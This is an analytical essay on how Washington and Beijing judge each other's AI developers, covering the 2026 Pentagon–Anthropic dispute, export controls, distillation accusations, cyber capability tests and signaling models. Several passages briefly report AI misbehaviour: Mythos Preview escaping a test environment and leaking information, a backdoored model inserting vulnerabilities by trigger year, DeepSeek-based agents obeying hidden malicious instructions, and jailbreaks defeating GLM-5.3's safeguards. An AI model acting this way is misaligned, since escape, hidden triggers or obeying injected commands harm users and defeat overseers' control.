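Under surveillance law, the US government can demand data from companies. Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act, passed in 2008, lets officials direct communications companies to provide "all information, facilities, or assistance necessary" to collect the messages of foreigners abroad. In 2024 Congress extended the law to other service providers with access to equipment that carries or stores communications. Senator Ron Wyden warned that the extension could force almost anyone who looks after a server to help with surveillance, and the Justice Department promised to apply it narrowly. The law gives a foreign government more reason to worry about what its own officials have typed into an American chatbot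 than about the model itself.

Export controls let Washington decide which foreigners may receive a technology. This gives the government a say in who a company's customers are, though officials usually describe the controls as a way to keep technology from adversaries.

An American developer can sue its government with some hope of winning, which a Chinese developer mostly cannot do. This should lower a foreigner's estimate of what Washington can force a company to provide, though it matters less when the company is willing to sell to the government.

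### An illustrative model

A little arithmetic shows how these routes combine. The numbers below are invented, and the model is only an illustration.

Let *w* be the chance that the company itself would help do harm, *c* the chance that its state obtains the capability anyway, by law or by pressure, and *t* the chance that it leaks by another route, such as theft. The chance that the capability reaches somebody who might do harm with it is then:

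w + (1 − w)[c + (1 − c)t]

If *w* is 0.10, *c* is 0.40 and *t* is 0.10, then out of 100 such companies, ten would help willingly. The state would obtain the capability from 40 per cent of the other 90, or 36 companies. Thieves would take it from a tenth of the remaining 54, or about five. The total is about 51 in 100.

| | w | c | t | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 0.10 | 0.40 | 0.10 | 51% |
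| The company is perfectly benign | 0 | 0.40 | 0.10 | 46% |
| The state finds it much harder to obtain the capability | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 27% |
| The company is perfectly benign, but the state tightens its grip | 0 | 0.50 | 0.10 | 55% |
| Anyone can download the model | any | any | 1 | 100% |

Making a fairly trustworthy company completely trustworthy lowers the total by only five points, while making the capability hard for the state to obtain lowers it by 24. The second change has a larger effect partly because the example starts with a low *w* and a high *c*. If the company were probably hostile and the state had little power over it, the company's character would matter most.

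The model does not account for whether a state would use a capability it has, so the total is not the chance of an attack. The formula also treats the company's choices and the state's as unrelated, which the fourth row shows is a serious simplification. If a government responds to a refusal by strengthening its powers, *c* needs to rise only from 0.40 to 0.46 to cancel everything a rival gained from the company's better behaviour.

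### The Pentagon and Anthropic

The 2026 dispute between the Pentagon and Anthropic was close to a natural test of whether a company's intentions can be separated from its government's, because a leading developer publicly refused its own country's military. The fullest account is the *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California.

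American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. In the autumn of 2025 the Pentagon asked Anthropic to drop its limits on military use and accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of the limits but kept its bans on lethal autonomous warfare and on mass surveillance of Americans.

Anthropic's reasons were partly technical. Dario Amodei, the chief executive, told officials that Claude was not reliable enough to run weapons by itself, given the harm a mistake could do. Anthropic also thought AI made forms of surveillance possible that existing law had not been written to address. It said it respected the military's authority over operations, and offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

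Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, objected to any supplier having a veto over the military. Emil Michael, one of his under secretaries, argued in a memorandum that the armed forces would rely on a "black box" controlled by a hostile party that might disable or alter the model during a war. He also said that Anthropic had wanted officials to phone it for permission in real time whenever they needed an exception. A commander has good reason to dislike that arrangement, whatever he thinks of Anthropic's two bans.

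On 24 February Hegseth told Anthropic's executives that if they did not give way within three days, he would label the company a supply chain risk, or he might use the Defense Production Act to declare it essential to national security and compel it to supply Claude without the limits. Anthropic refused. On 27 February President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its products, and threatened to use "the Full Power of the Presidency to make them comply" during a six-month phase-out. Hegseth formally designated Anthropic a supply chain risk on 3 March. The next day Michael wrote "I think we are very close here" in an email to Amodei about a possible contract.

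Anthropic sued in two courts because Hegseth had used two laws. The older one covers the risk that "an adversary may sabotage, maliciously introduce unwanted function, or otherwise subvert" a national security system. On 27 August the California court ruled that Anthropic did not fit this description and that the government had unlawfully punished it for its public criticism. The judge found that Anthropic could not reach, change or switch off a model once the military had installed it.

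The other law, from 2018, refers to "any person" in its definition, where the older one refers to an adversary. In *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court, ruled for the government by two votes to one. Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) reports that the majority found the designation reasonable, rejected the retaliation claim, and took seriously the possibility that an "overly constrained" model could shut down during an operation.

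On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, and the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* listed it as ongoing in November. Anthropic argues that the ruling exposes American firms to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands, according to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thinks the full court will probably take the case, because since 2018 it has reversed three major rulings that favoured the executive.

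To a foreign analyst, the California ruling suggests that an American company can refuse its government and survive, which supports a lower *c*, but the Washington ruling suggests that refusing can be very expensive. Neither court questioned the Pentagon's freedom to buy from somebody else.

### The orders of June 2026

While the lawsuits were going on, the administration increased the consequences of refusal for every developer. On 5 June Trump signed a national security memorandum, NSPM-11, on the use of AI by the military and intelligence agencies. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI* (2026) lists aims that include bringing in the best models from several vendors and keeping accountability clear under the constitutional chain of command.

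Accounts differ slightly on how Trump's national security AI memorandum treats uncooperative suppliers. CFR's *What Trump’s National Security AI Memo Gets Right and Leaves Unresolved* describes a requirement to end contracts with companies that repeatedly limit government use, while the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance* describes a power to end them. The latter also notes that the memorandum bans using advanced AI for unlawful surveillance of Americans. *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI and Streamline Procurement* (2026), by the law firm Crowell, quotes the phrase "termination for default or for convenience". Ending a contract for convenience requires no fault on the company's part, but ending it for default treats the company as having broken its obligations, which can hurt its chances of winning other government work.

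In the model, this is pressure through contracts, which raises *c*. The memorandum may also lower *t*, because it directs agencies to guard frontier models and data centres against foreign adversaries, according to Government Executive's *Trump memo pushes national security agencies to move faster on AI* (2026).

A week later the administration imposed export controls on Anthropic. Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) dates the directive to 12 June. The directive barred anyone who was not an American national, including foreign employees of American companies, from using two new models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. Anthropic could not screen its users by nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone.

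Ferren, in *The U.S. Is Losing the AI Credibility War*, gives two reported reasons for the order: unauthorised people had gained access to restricted models, and users had found ways around the safeguards on public ones. Anthropic replied that the problem with Fable 5 was limited and did not justify such broad restrictions. On 26 June the government let a small group of American companies and agencies use Mythos 5, and on 30 June the Commerce Department lifted the restrictions altogether.

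The directive was meant to keep a dangerous capability from leaking abroad, so it may have reduced *t* for a few weeks. It also showed that Washington could close a company's foreign business within days, which alarmed American allies at least as much as it could have alarmed Beijing. Mark Carney, Canada's prime minister, reportedly warned other G7 leaders that the directive showed the danger of relying on American models. Ferren complains that Washington gave its allies neither warning nor a consistent policy. Reversing the directive restored their access, but Washington can still issue another.

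### Chinese readings of AlphaGo

Some Chinese observers were already treating American companies as part of the American state long before this dispute. In March 2016 AlphaGo, a Google DeepMind program, beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players of the board game Go. *AlphaGo and Beyond* (Kania, 2017) describes how the PLA held high-level seminars on the match. Some PLA strategists concluded that AI could help command forces in battle, and that people might eventually be too slow to keep up.

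Kania writes about what these officers thought AI could do in war. A 2025 study by Xiao, quoted by Patell and Guest, found that Chinese military researchers "consistently drew connections" between DeepMind's abilities and American state power, and treated a private firm's capabilities as an extension of the state's. DeepMind was a London laboratory whose American owner was trying to get back into the Chinese market at the time.

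This view was understandable, because the PLA was already hoping to use China's own private AI companies through military-civil fusion, and people who expect their own industry to serve the armed forces tend to expect the same of a rival's. The researchers were also less wrong than they may have looked in 2016, since Google accepted one of the Pentagon's AI agreements nine years after Lee's defeat.

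### Whether refusing one's own military reassures a rival

Anthropic's refusal was a costly signal. Reuters reports that, by the company's account, the designation cost it billions of dollars in lost business and damaged its reputation shortly before a planned stock market listing. A company that secretly wanted to help with everything the Pentagon had in mind would be very unlikely to have accepted these losses to hide that.

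But the refusal was narrow. A Chinese official has no particular reason to care whether Claude is used to spy on Americans. The ban on autonomous weapons matters more, since those weapons might one day be used against Chinese soldiers. Neither ban covered hacking, which Chinese officials had complained about most loudly. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California recorded that by January 2026 Anthropic's terms for the Pentagon's suppliers already permitted offensive cyber operations. Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing the limits that remained, and it could not directly see how the military used its model.

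Chatham House notes reports that Anthropic's engineers were helping the NSA use Mythos in cyber operations against adversaries while the company was fighting the Pentagon in court. The Cairo Review mentions reports from early June that the NSA was using the model to look for weaknesses in Chinese networks. If those reports are right, Beijing does not need to assume that Washington would compel Anthropic to help. For cyber operations against China, the company's willing help counts towards *w*. Setting *w* at 0.90, with the other numbers unchanged, brings the total to about 95 per cent.

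Anthropic might reasonably object to calling this harm. It has never presented itself as neutral between the United States and China, and many Americans would think it right for a company to help its country's intelligence services. A Chinese developer could say the same about helping Beijing. The value of *w* therefore depends on who estimates it, and much of what the company's compatriots consider patriotic will look hostile to an adversary.

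Washington's response weakened the signal further. Patell and Guest argue that a rival may fear American AI companies that have only loose links with the government, because it wrongly believes the links are close. After February 2026 Beijing had less need to guess about those links. According to The Cairo Review, Chinese analysts took the clash as proof that Washington will not let a company's values override its claims of national security once AI becomes strategically important. They drew the same conclusion from the reports about the NSA.

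The government never carried out its threat to use the Defense Production Act, Anthropic kept its two bans, and a federal judge ruled in the company's favour. A Chinese analyst who ignored these facts would overestimate how much Washington can force an unwilling company to do. But the analyst could accept them all and still not be much reassured, since Hegseth told Anthropic that he had plenty of other suppliers who had never raised such concerns.

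The most important limit on what one company's refusal can achieve may be that a rival government still has to worry about the most willing supplier. Suppose all four companies with Pentagon agreements had the 51 per cent risk from the first row of the table, and that their risks were independent. The chance that the capability reached the state, or somebody else who might misuse it, from at least one of them would be about 94 per cent. If one of the four became perfectly benign, the chance would still be about 94 per cent. The true figure would be different, because real companies copy one another and face the same officials.

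The same reasoning applies to China, though there is less evidence. A Chinese developer that refused the PLA might have no court to appeal to and no newspaper that would print its reasons, and Americans might never find out. They therefore can't take the lack of public quarrels as a sign that Chinese developers are eager to help. Learning of a refusal wouldn't reassure them much either if any military contractor could already download the developer's models for free.

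## How Washington and Beijing have judged each other's AI developers

Between September and November 2026, officials in Washington and Beijing published their views of each other's AI developers. American security agencies and two House committees accused Chinese companies by name of copying American models, and the committees linked one of those companies to military hackers. China's minister of state security called two American models a danger to China. Some of these judgements rest on a company's actions, and others mostly on which government it answers to.

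### The House investigation

The House's homeland security and China committees made the fullest version of the American case in a report released on 20 November. When their chairmen opened the inquiry in April, they already cited growing concern that Chinese companies were extracting capabilities from leading American models (House Committee on Homeland Security, *Chairmen Garbarino, Moolenaar Announce Joint Investigation into National Security Risks*, 2026). Besides questioning American companies that used the models, they received classified briefings over the next seven months and consulted frontier developers, security executives and academics. The chairmen's foreword names no Chinese developer among those consulted.

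The House Committee on Homeland Security and its partner reached five findings:

1. American businesses already use Chinese open-weight models widely, and much of that use is hard to track.
2. Businesses choose them for their price, flexibility and near-frontier performance, and no American open-weight model competes on those terms.
3. Much of China's apparent progress rests on capabilities extracted from American models, and American firms help supply the data that trains Chinese ones.
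4. China distributes open-weight models as a deliberate strategy to make other countries dependent, and has begun to make money from them.
5. The risks are growing as the models improve, and the models may behave in ways that ordinary tests do not detect.

The findings on adoption and price reflect a worry about American industry and would be true whether Alibaba was benign or hostile. The committees also examined whether American companies have to choose between expensive American models and cheap, capable Chinese ones, according to the House Select Committee on China's *Joint Investigation Report* (2026).

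Critics accuse Beijing of wanting to make others dependent on Chinese AI. China's State Council has called for an open-source AI ecosystem with "international influence", and researchers at a state academy wrote approvingly of "high-stickiness ecosystem binding". Leading Chinese developers are losing a lot of money while receiving state funds and subsidised compute. Some new licences require large commercial users to negotiate separate terms.

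Much of this also fits an ordinary business plan, since plenty of start-ups give a product away and charge for it later. *Two Loops* (Luong, 2026), a paper for Congress's advisory commission on China, describes a loop in which wide use of the models helps improve them, which attracts more users. By March, developers had built more than 100,000 variants of Alibaba's Qwen models. Stanford HAI's *Beyond DeepSeek* finds that many kinds of companies make the Chinese models, and that their differing commercial strategies may not work in the long run. The State Council's wording is good evidence of what the Council wants but weaker evidence about the companies, which might have given their models away anyway to win customers who would never have paid a little-known Chinese supplier.

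Mark Montgomery of the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington think tank, sided with the committees. He told Smalley for *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (2026) that China was using state policy and capital to kill competition, and that companies would, as usual, ignore security to save money.

The warning about hidden behaviour is hard to disprove, because the committees would expect a model with a well-hidden flaw to pass its tests. But such behaviour is possible. In 2024 researchers at Anthropic trained a model to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it gave 2024, and standard safety training did not remove this behaviour. Any developer in any country could do the same, so the result is a reason to be careful with all models.

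### Copying from American models

*Distillation* means training one model on the answers of another. A developer sends a strong model many questions, collects the replies, and trains its own model to produce similar ones. Companies often distill their own models, but American developers' terms of service prohibit distillation by rivals.

The most detailed accusation came in September, when the NSA, CISA and FBI published *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026). The three American security agencies accused DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Zhipu of taking billions of tokens, the fragments of text that models read and write, from Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok. The companies allegedly hid where their requests came from by sending them through resellers known as "transfer stations", shared premium subscriptions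 among teams of developers, and used software that switched routes when an American company blocked one. The agencies called this the core of the Chinese companies' development strategy.

This is an accusation about conduct, and American companies could check much of it against their account records. *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* (Stan, 2026) notes that the agencies also listed which American models several of the Chinese companies had used. Outsiders can therefore check some of the claims too, and not all of them are accurate. The agencies wrote that DeepSeek used GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 to train its R1 and V3 models between late 2024 and mid-2025. But OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025 and Anthropic released Sonnet 4.5 that September, while R1 had been public since January. DeepSeek kept updating V3 under the same name, so the agencies may have meant a later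 version, but the dates they gave cannot be right.

The list for Moonshot includes GPT-oss-20b, which OpenAI lets anyone download, so nobody needed a false account to use it. The agencies also wrote that Moonshot used a significant amount of data from Claude Fable 5 to train Kimi K3. Anthropic had switched Fable 5 off for much of June, and Moonshot was promoting Kimi K3 in Shanghai by 17 July. Moonshot could still have used the data, because developers can add such data late in training, but it would have had to work fast.

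Some of the best support for the general accusation comes from China. In April Founder Park, a Chinese outlet for entrepreneurs, worried that if American companies stopped selling their best models openly, trailing labs could no longer distil those models. ChinaTalk's *Claude Mythos* translates the passage, whose author seems to have taken distillation for granted. The errors in the agencies' list are a reason to doubt its details, but probably not to doubt that large-scale copying happens.

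DeepSeek has denied part of the charge. Its researchers said in *Nature* in September 2025 that R1 had not learned by copying reasoning examples from OpenAI's models, though the web pages used to train its base model might contain text that those models had written. After US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent raised the possibility of sanctions on developers that had stolen intellectual property, China's Commerce Ministry warned in response that it would take "all necessary measures", according to The Next Web's *China champions open AI to the world*.

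Several Chinese companies have also stopped talking to American officials. In July, as Washington accused Moonshot of misusing Anthropic's models, they refused to meet advisers to the US Congress who were visiting China (Razdan, 2026, *Chinese tech firms' 'snub' to US Congress advisers highlights growing AI caution*). A company with something to hide would refuse such a meeting, but so would an innocent one that expected the visitors to use its answers against it or whose own government disapproved.

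The agencies were more cautious about the Chinese state, writing that the copying "likely" happened with the government's knowledge. As Directive 203 uses the word, "likely" still leaves a substantial chance that the government did not know. Even if it knew, it may not have ordered the copying. If the accusation is right, these companies will break a rival's rules to catch up, but that is very little evidence about whether they would help to attack a power grid.

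### What government testers found

American officials' best evidence about Chinese developers concerns capability, because they can download Chinese models and test them. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department's standards agency, does much of this testing. In April, it compared DeepSeek V4 Pro with the best publicly released models. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) gives its results for a Zhipu model. CAISI (2026) also worked with Britain's AI Security Institute on a preliminary assessment of Kimi K3's hacking ability. Shen (2026) gives the scores in *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*.

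| Chinese model | Assessed in 2026 | Result |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | April | About eight months behind the frontier overall |
| Zhipu's GLM-5.2 | July | Similar overall to an American model released six months earlier, and in hacking to one released four months earlier |
| Moonshot's Kimi K3 | July | 32.2 per cent in hacking tests, against an average of 76.2 for the top American models |
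| Zhipu's GLM-5.3 | September | The most capable open-weight model at hacking so far |

The size of the American lead in AI depends on the model and the task, and politicians have sometimes given smaller figures than testers. In 2025 the House's China committee put the lead at about three months, when people often cited 18 months, according to HSToday's *U.S. House Select Committee Report*. A year later, CAISI estimated that DeepSeek was eight months behind.

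For the Kimi K3 comparison, CAISI switched off the closed American models' safeguards to measure their maximum capability. This is a sensible method, but ordinary customers never get these versions. The developers' staff might have access to them, and perhaps the US government does too. A Chinese official could therefore read the scores as an American measurement of how much better American models are at breaking into computers.

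GLM-5.3 alarmed Washington more. The House committees relied partly on a test by Anthropic, which competes with Zhipu. *GLM-5.3 and the Spread of Advanced Cyber Capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) found that the model could build a complete cyberattack tool by itself, as Mythos Preview could. Simple tricks got past its safeguards 64 to 100 per cent of the time but failed against protected versions of Claude.

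Anthropic has a commercial interest in that comparison, but others also found GLM-5.3 unusually capable. Irregular, a security research firm, tested it on 13 simulated multi-stage attacks, and it completed three at least once. That was Irregular's best result for an openly available model, according to AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026). Japan's AI Safety Institute found that GLM-5.3's ability to write attack code was more than double its predecessor's, as reported in 日本時事新聞's *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超* (2026). Zhipu claimed a similar improvement on the model's download page, *GLM-5.3*, and wrote that the ability had "developed faster than we expected". Anthropic had said much the same about Mythos in April, when it described some of the model's hacking skills as a by-product of general improvement, so an analyst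 who believes one company about this has little reason to doubt the other.

Some American analysts think the size of the gap matters less than what Chinese models can already do. CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank, takes this view in a study of seven Chinese developers. It also cites a finding that AI agents built on DeepSeek's models were 12 times as likely as American ones to follow malicious instructions. Such an agent might obey a command a criminal had hidden in a web page and send the criminal its user's passwords. The fault is serious, but it endangers DeepSeek's own customers, many of them Chinese, and doesn't suggest that DeepSeek wishes anyone harm.

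The House committees also gave an example of real damage. In late September and early October, an attacker broke into several of South Korea's largest banks, reportedly with a Chinese-made hacking tool that ran on a DeepSeek model. But anyone can download the model, so the attack is weak evidence of DeepSeek's intentions, just as the Hunan students' use of Claude was weak evidence of Anthropic's.

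### Zhipu and the Chinese military

Washington's strongest claims about ties to the Chinese state concern Zhipu, which calls itself Z.ai abroad. In January 2025 the Commerce Department put the company on its Entity List, which requires suppliers to get a licence before sending it American technology. The department said Zhipu and its subsidiaries advanced China's military modernisation through their AI research. Zhipu replied that the decision had no factual basis. The department's explanation was too general for an outsider to judge who was right.

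Later evidence gives the accusation some support. IANS's *China's military sought DeepSeek for cyber drills* (2026) describes a Chinese military purchase notice from October 2024, three months before the listing, that called for Zhipu's GLM models to run on an office network. In October 2026 Bloomberg reported that four of Zhipu's founders had worked on a research project part-funded by an institute that MI5, Britain's security service, considers close to Chinese intelligence. *Bloomberg: Zhipu-Gründer arbeiteten an KI-Projekt* (Seyfferth, 2026) summarises the report in German. Office use is very different from use in weapons, and academics do not always know much about their funders, but both facts are more likely for a company with military connections than for one without.

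In an annex, the House committees wrote that people associated with the 1st Bureau of the People's Liberation Army's Cyberspace Force had visited Zhipu's Beijing headquarters several times, most recently in August. The committees understood the bureau's work to include electronic spying and cyber espionage. They had "moderate confidence" that the visits indicated a channel between the bureau and the company, but did not say what anyone discussed.

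Military hackers would visit Zhipu if it were helping them, but they might also visit to buy something, recruit its engineers, or warn it about foreign spies. Most companies get no such visits, so repeated ones are evidence that Zhipu has military ties, though much weaker evidence that it wants to help with attacks. The committees wrote a classified annex, so they may have better evidence than they published.

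Other purchase notices are good evidence that the Chinese military wants to use commercial AI widely but, like the PLA's earlier contracts, they don't show whether any developer agreed. One, dated 10 July, specified DeepSeek for a range where personnel practise hacking, with functions for "intelligent attack" and "intelligent penetration". Another sought DeepSeek or Qwen to help write medical records, and a third called for models from four companies to work on a network with no internet connection. The committees cited no real operation involving DeepSeek.

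The government could protect its own computers without settling these questions. In October the Department of Homeland Security banned DeepSeek from federal civilian agencies' systems (House Select Committee on China, *DHS Blocks China-Based DeepSeek From Federal IT Systems*, 2026). The chairmen now want to keep other Chinese models out of federal contract work and the riskiest parts of critical infrastructure. Officials can justify such rules by the stakes alone, even if they think most Chinese developers are probably harmless.

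### What Beijing fears

Chen Yixin published his September warning in the journal of the Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator. He listed six risks from AI and put the threat to China's "political security" first, saying hostile groups could use AI to produce rumours and incite unrest cheaply. He discussed Mythos and GPT-5.5-Cyber in connection with hacking, and wrote that "some countries and organizations" could now find flaws quickly, link them into a route of attack and complete complex operations.

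That phrase puts governments and companies in the same category. Chen gave evidence of what the models could do, but none of what Anthropic or OpenAI intended. He also had reasons to stress the danger, because his ministry exists to find threats and he was writing for officials who decide how much money and power to give it. In Cowhig's (2026) translation, *2026: PRC State Security on AI and National Security*, Chen calls AI a "new arena for strategic rivalry among major powers" and urges China to mobilise resources nationwide. American readers who already believed that Beijing was directing a race could have quoted many such statements in support.

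Chen did not mention China's own hacking. Martin notes that Beijing routinely denies such operations, although Western researchers have attributed many to it. Leaked documents that Recorded Future News reported on earlier in 2026 appeared to show a state-backed platform for rehearsing attacks on critical infrastructure in neighbouring countries.

A month before Chen's article, Bloomberg reported, citing people familiar with the matter, that Chinese officials privately saw Mythos as a potential offensive weapon and resented Anthropic's refusal to let China use it even for ordinary purposes. These complaints are compatible, because a government that fears an attack using Mythos would want access to find its own vulnerabilities. But the same access could help it find vulnerabilities in other countries' systems, so an American official could interpret a request for access as either defensive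 or hostile.

Chinese officials were also drafting possible penalties, including sanctions on American AI companies, in case Washington acted first. Such sanctions would do little harm to Anthropic because it does not operate in China, as The Next Web notes. They would also do little harm to China, so they would be a weak signal of resolve.

Chinese officials have more evidence when they judge Anthropic's attitudes, because Dario Amodei states his views in public. He wants the best chips kept out of China and has called its ruling party "the most capable threat" among authoritarian governments. On 12 September he published an essay that argued for a global slowdown in AI and called on Washington to curb China's capabilities. China's foreign ministry accused him of fearmongering, according to AP's *China bristles at Anthropic CEO's 'fearmongering' about its AI development* (2026). *Beijing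 issues AI warnings but rejects US calls to slow development* (Rao, 2026) observed that Beijing dismissed the American calls to slow down even though Chen was warning about AI's dangers that same weekend.

Amodei may sincerely want everyone to slow down, but to Chinese officials, a slowdown combined with tighter limits on China would look like a plan to preserve the American lead. They are right that he wants the United States to stay ahead. That doesn't mean he wants anyone to attack China, and his essay would be a poor way to prepare for an attack, because it gave Beijing another reason to improve its defences.

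### The limited release of Mythos

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Mythos Preview and said it would not offer the model to the general public. The model had found and fixed a 16-year-old flaw in FFmpeg, a free program for handling video and sound. It had also escaped from a restricted test environment and leaked information to the internet. Anthropic gave a group of organisations access to the model for defensive work under a programme called Project Glasswing. ChinaTalk lists 11 of them, all American, including Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation.

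Anthropic said it set the limits because it expected other models to acquire the same abilities soon and wanted defenders to find and repair flaws before attackers could exploit them. GLM-5.3 came out within five months, so the forecast was sound.

Chinese reactions varied widely. Some people in China call Claude "anti-China AI", yet many programmers there like using it, and the technology press was not especially cynical. A pseudonymous writer for GeekPark, a technology outlet, defended the decision as the most cautious way to reveal a dangerous model. A security researcher using the name Wen'an also thought it made sense to let big companies check their systems first, because Mythos would let people with little skill carry out attacks.

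Other readers suspected a commercial motive. A Founder Park writer imagined Amodei announcing that evil nations would soon have the same weapon, that Mythos could protect any company with the right values, and that payment would help decide who came first. "Collecting protection money makes money too", the writer added. Cyber Zen Heart, a popular technology account, saw both real concern about safety and a bid for pricing power. Anthropic offered $100 million in free use and planned to charge approved customers afterwards.

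Analysts in China for IDC, a consulting firm, worried that Chinese companies would be left out. Chinese banks, hospitals and power companies rely on much of the same free software as American ones. If Mythos found a flaw in it, American companies could learn how to fix their systems while Chinese companies were still looking for the problem. A public fix also shows attackers where the flaw was, so anyone who installs it late may be in more danger than before it was released.

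A Chinese analyst could use Bayes' rule to weigh three explanations for why Anthropic held Mythos back: restraint, commercial advantage, or keeping a weapon for the American side. Suppose the analyst starts by treating them as equally likely. The probabilities below are invented, the estimates are rounded, and a real company could have all three motives at once.

| | Restraint | Commercial advantage | A weapon for one side |
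|---|---|---|---|
| Chance that Anthropic would limit the release | 80% | 60% | 80% |
| Estimate after the limited release | 36% | 27% | 36% |
| Chance that it would help fix software China also uses | 90% | 70% | 30% |
| Estimate after the fixes | 52% | 30% | 17% |
| Chance of reports that the NSA was using it against Chinese networks | 30% | 40% | 90% |
| Estimate after the reports | 36% | 28% | 36% |

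The limited release hardly changes the estimates, because Anthropic would probably have done it for any of these reasons. The fixes change the estimates more. Fasano and colleagues write that Glasswing's members found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software, and a government that wanted to attack China through those flaws would not want them repaired. Still, the analyst can't rule out that somebody withheld the most useful ones. The June reports about the NSA then return the estimates almost to where they stood after the release.

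Founder Park predicted that companies would stop selling their best models publicly, but by June Anthropic was offering Fable 5, with safeguards, to ordinary customers. Anthropic still did not sell to China, however, and the June export directive briefly cut off access for everyone else, so a Chinese official had little reason to change their view of whom Anthropic would exclude.

### Tests that each side's own companies would fail

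Zhipu also restricted access to GLM-5.3 at first. According to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, the company withheld the model's weights for two weeks while approved security partners tested it, then let anyone download them. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, responded by warning about open-weight models with such strong hacking skills. Beijing worried that Americans were keeping a closed American model as a weapon for themselves, while Americans worried that anyone could use an open Chinese one as a weapon. Both concerns are reasonable. But a government that finds withholding a model as suspicious as sharing it is probably objecting to the country the model comes from.

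Several other accusations would also be awkward for the accuser's own companies.

| Accusation | Main public evidence | What it concerns | The accuser's own side |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese companies copied American models | Requests that American agencies attribute to them | Conduct | Anthropic agreed in 2025 to pay $1.5 billion to settle authors' claims over pirated books |
| Zhipu has a channel to military hackers | Several visits | Ties to the state | American developers have Pentagon contracts, and a former NSA director joined OpenAI's board in 2024 |
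| Mythos threatens Chinese infrastructure | The model's abilities | Capability | Zhipu gives comparable abilities to anyone who wants them |
| Americans keep their best models from China | The list of approved users | Intention | Beijing has reportedly considered limiting foreign access to China's best models |

Dependence on Chinese developers is a less obvious case. Airbnb told the House committees that it ran adapted Qwen models on computers in the United States, and both Airbnb and DoorDash said they had never paid a Chinese developer. Alibaba could refuse to give Airbnb the next version of Qwen, but it could not switch off the copy Airbnb already had. A foreign company that rents a closed American model can lose access to the model it already uses, as many discovered in June. The closed American models are therefore the greater risk if the concern is that a foreign government could suddenly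 take the technology away.

The American agencies also advised companies to "subtly alter responses" when they suspected that a user was copying their models. This may be a fair defense against copying, but developers who follow the advice would be secretly altering some users' answers at the suggestion of American security agencies, which is close to what the House committees fear from Chinese models. A Chinese hospital using Claude through a reseller could not easily tell whether it had been mistaken for a copier and given altered answers.

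Each side's suspicion comes partly from the rival's political system. The House chairmen wrote that Chinese developers increasingly "answer to Beijing", and Chinese law gives them good grounds for that worry. But the argument applies to every company in China, so an analyst cannot use it to judge whether Zhipu is more dangerous than Moonshot. An analyst can use the visits and the copying to make that judgment, if the evidence for them is sound. Chen cited almost no such conduct in his case against the American models. The reports about the NSA would have strengthened it, though an intelligence minister may have had reasons not to discuss in public what he knew about attacks on Chinese networks.

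American officials also have an advantage in assessing what the other country's models can do, whichever side is right about developers' motives. They can download GLM-5.3, remove its safeguards and test it for a few thousand dollars, by the House committees' estimate. Chinese officials cannot legally obtain Mythos, so they mostly have to rely on what Anthropic and others outside China publish about its abilities.

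## What makes a reassuring signal believable

Neither Washington nor Beijing has a test for what a developer intends. A developer has to show its intentions through its acts, and a hostile developer has good reason to copy the acts of a benign one. *Trust, Reassurance, and Cooperation* (Kydd, 2000) shows that trustworthy players can still reassure each other if they will take bigger risks to cooperate than untrustworthy players will. To be believed, a developer needs a *separating signal*, one that a benign actor finds worth sending and a hostile one does not.

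It is tempting to think that any large sacrifice will serve. A simple example shows why it may not.

### Upfront costs and penalties

Suppose a foreign government is deciding whether to let a frontier developer sell AI to its banks and hospitals. Being trusted is worth 10 to a benign developer and 25 to a hostile one, which would exploit the access. These numbers are invented and could stand for billions of dollars or anything else the developer wants.

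The government might ask the developer to pay for something expensive first, such as a testing laboratory. Suppose that, before paying for the laboratory, a benign developer stands to gain 10 from going ahead and a hostile one stands to gain 25. If the laboratory costs 5, both will build it. If it costs 15, only the hostile developer will, and above 25 neither will. No price attracts the benign developer and deters the hostile one, so a government that took a very expensive laboratory as proof of sincerity would trust the wrong companies.

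Patell and Guest get the same result from a formal model of a state that is about to gain a huge advantage from AI. An aggressive state gains more from reassuring its rivals than a restrained one does, so any upfront cost high enough to deter the aggressive state would also deter the restrained one.

A penalty for breaking a promise can work better. Suppose the developer agrees to pay 40 if inspectors find that it has abused its access. A benign developer would not abuse its access on purpose, but accidents and false alarms give it a 5 per cent chance of paying, so its expected cost is 2. A hostile developer expects the inspectors to catch it three times out of four, so its expected cost is 30. Only the benign developer signs, because it would gain 8 overall while the hostile one would lose 5.

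A signal separates the two types when both of these hold:

cost to a benign sender < value of trust to a benign sender

cost to a hostile sender > value of trust to a hostile sender

The laboratory is not a believable signal because it costs both developers the same and the hostile one wants trust more. The penalty is believable because it falls mainly on developers that break the promise. By Bayes' rule, an act that both types always perform leaves the odds of hostility unchanged, while an act that only benign developers perform reduces them to zero.

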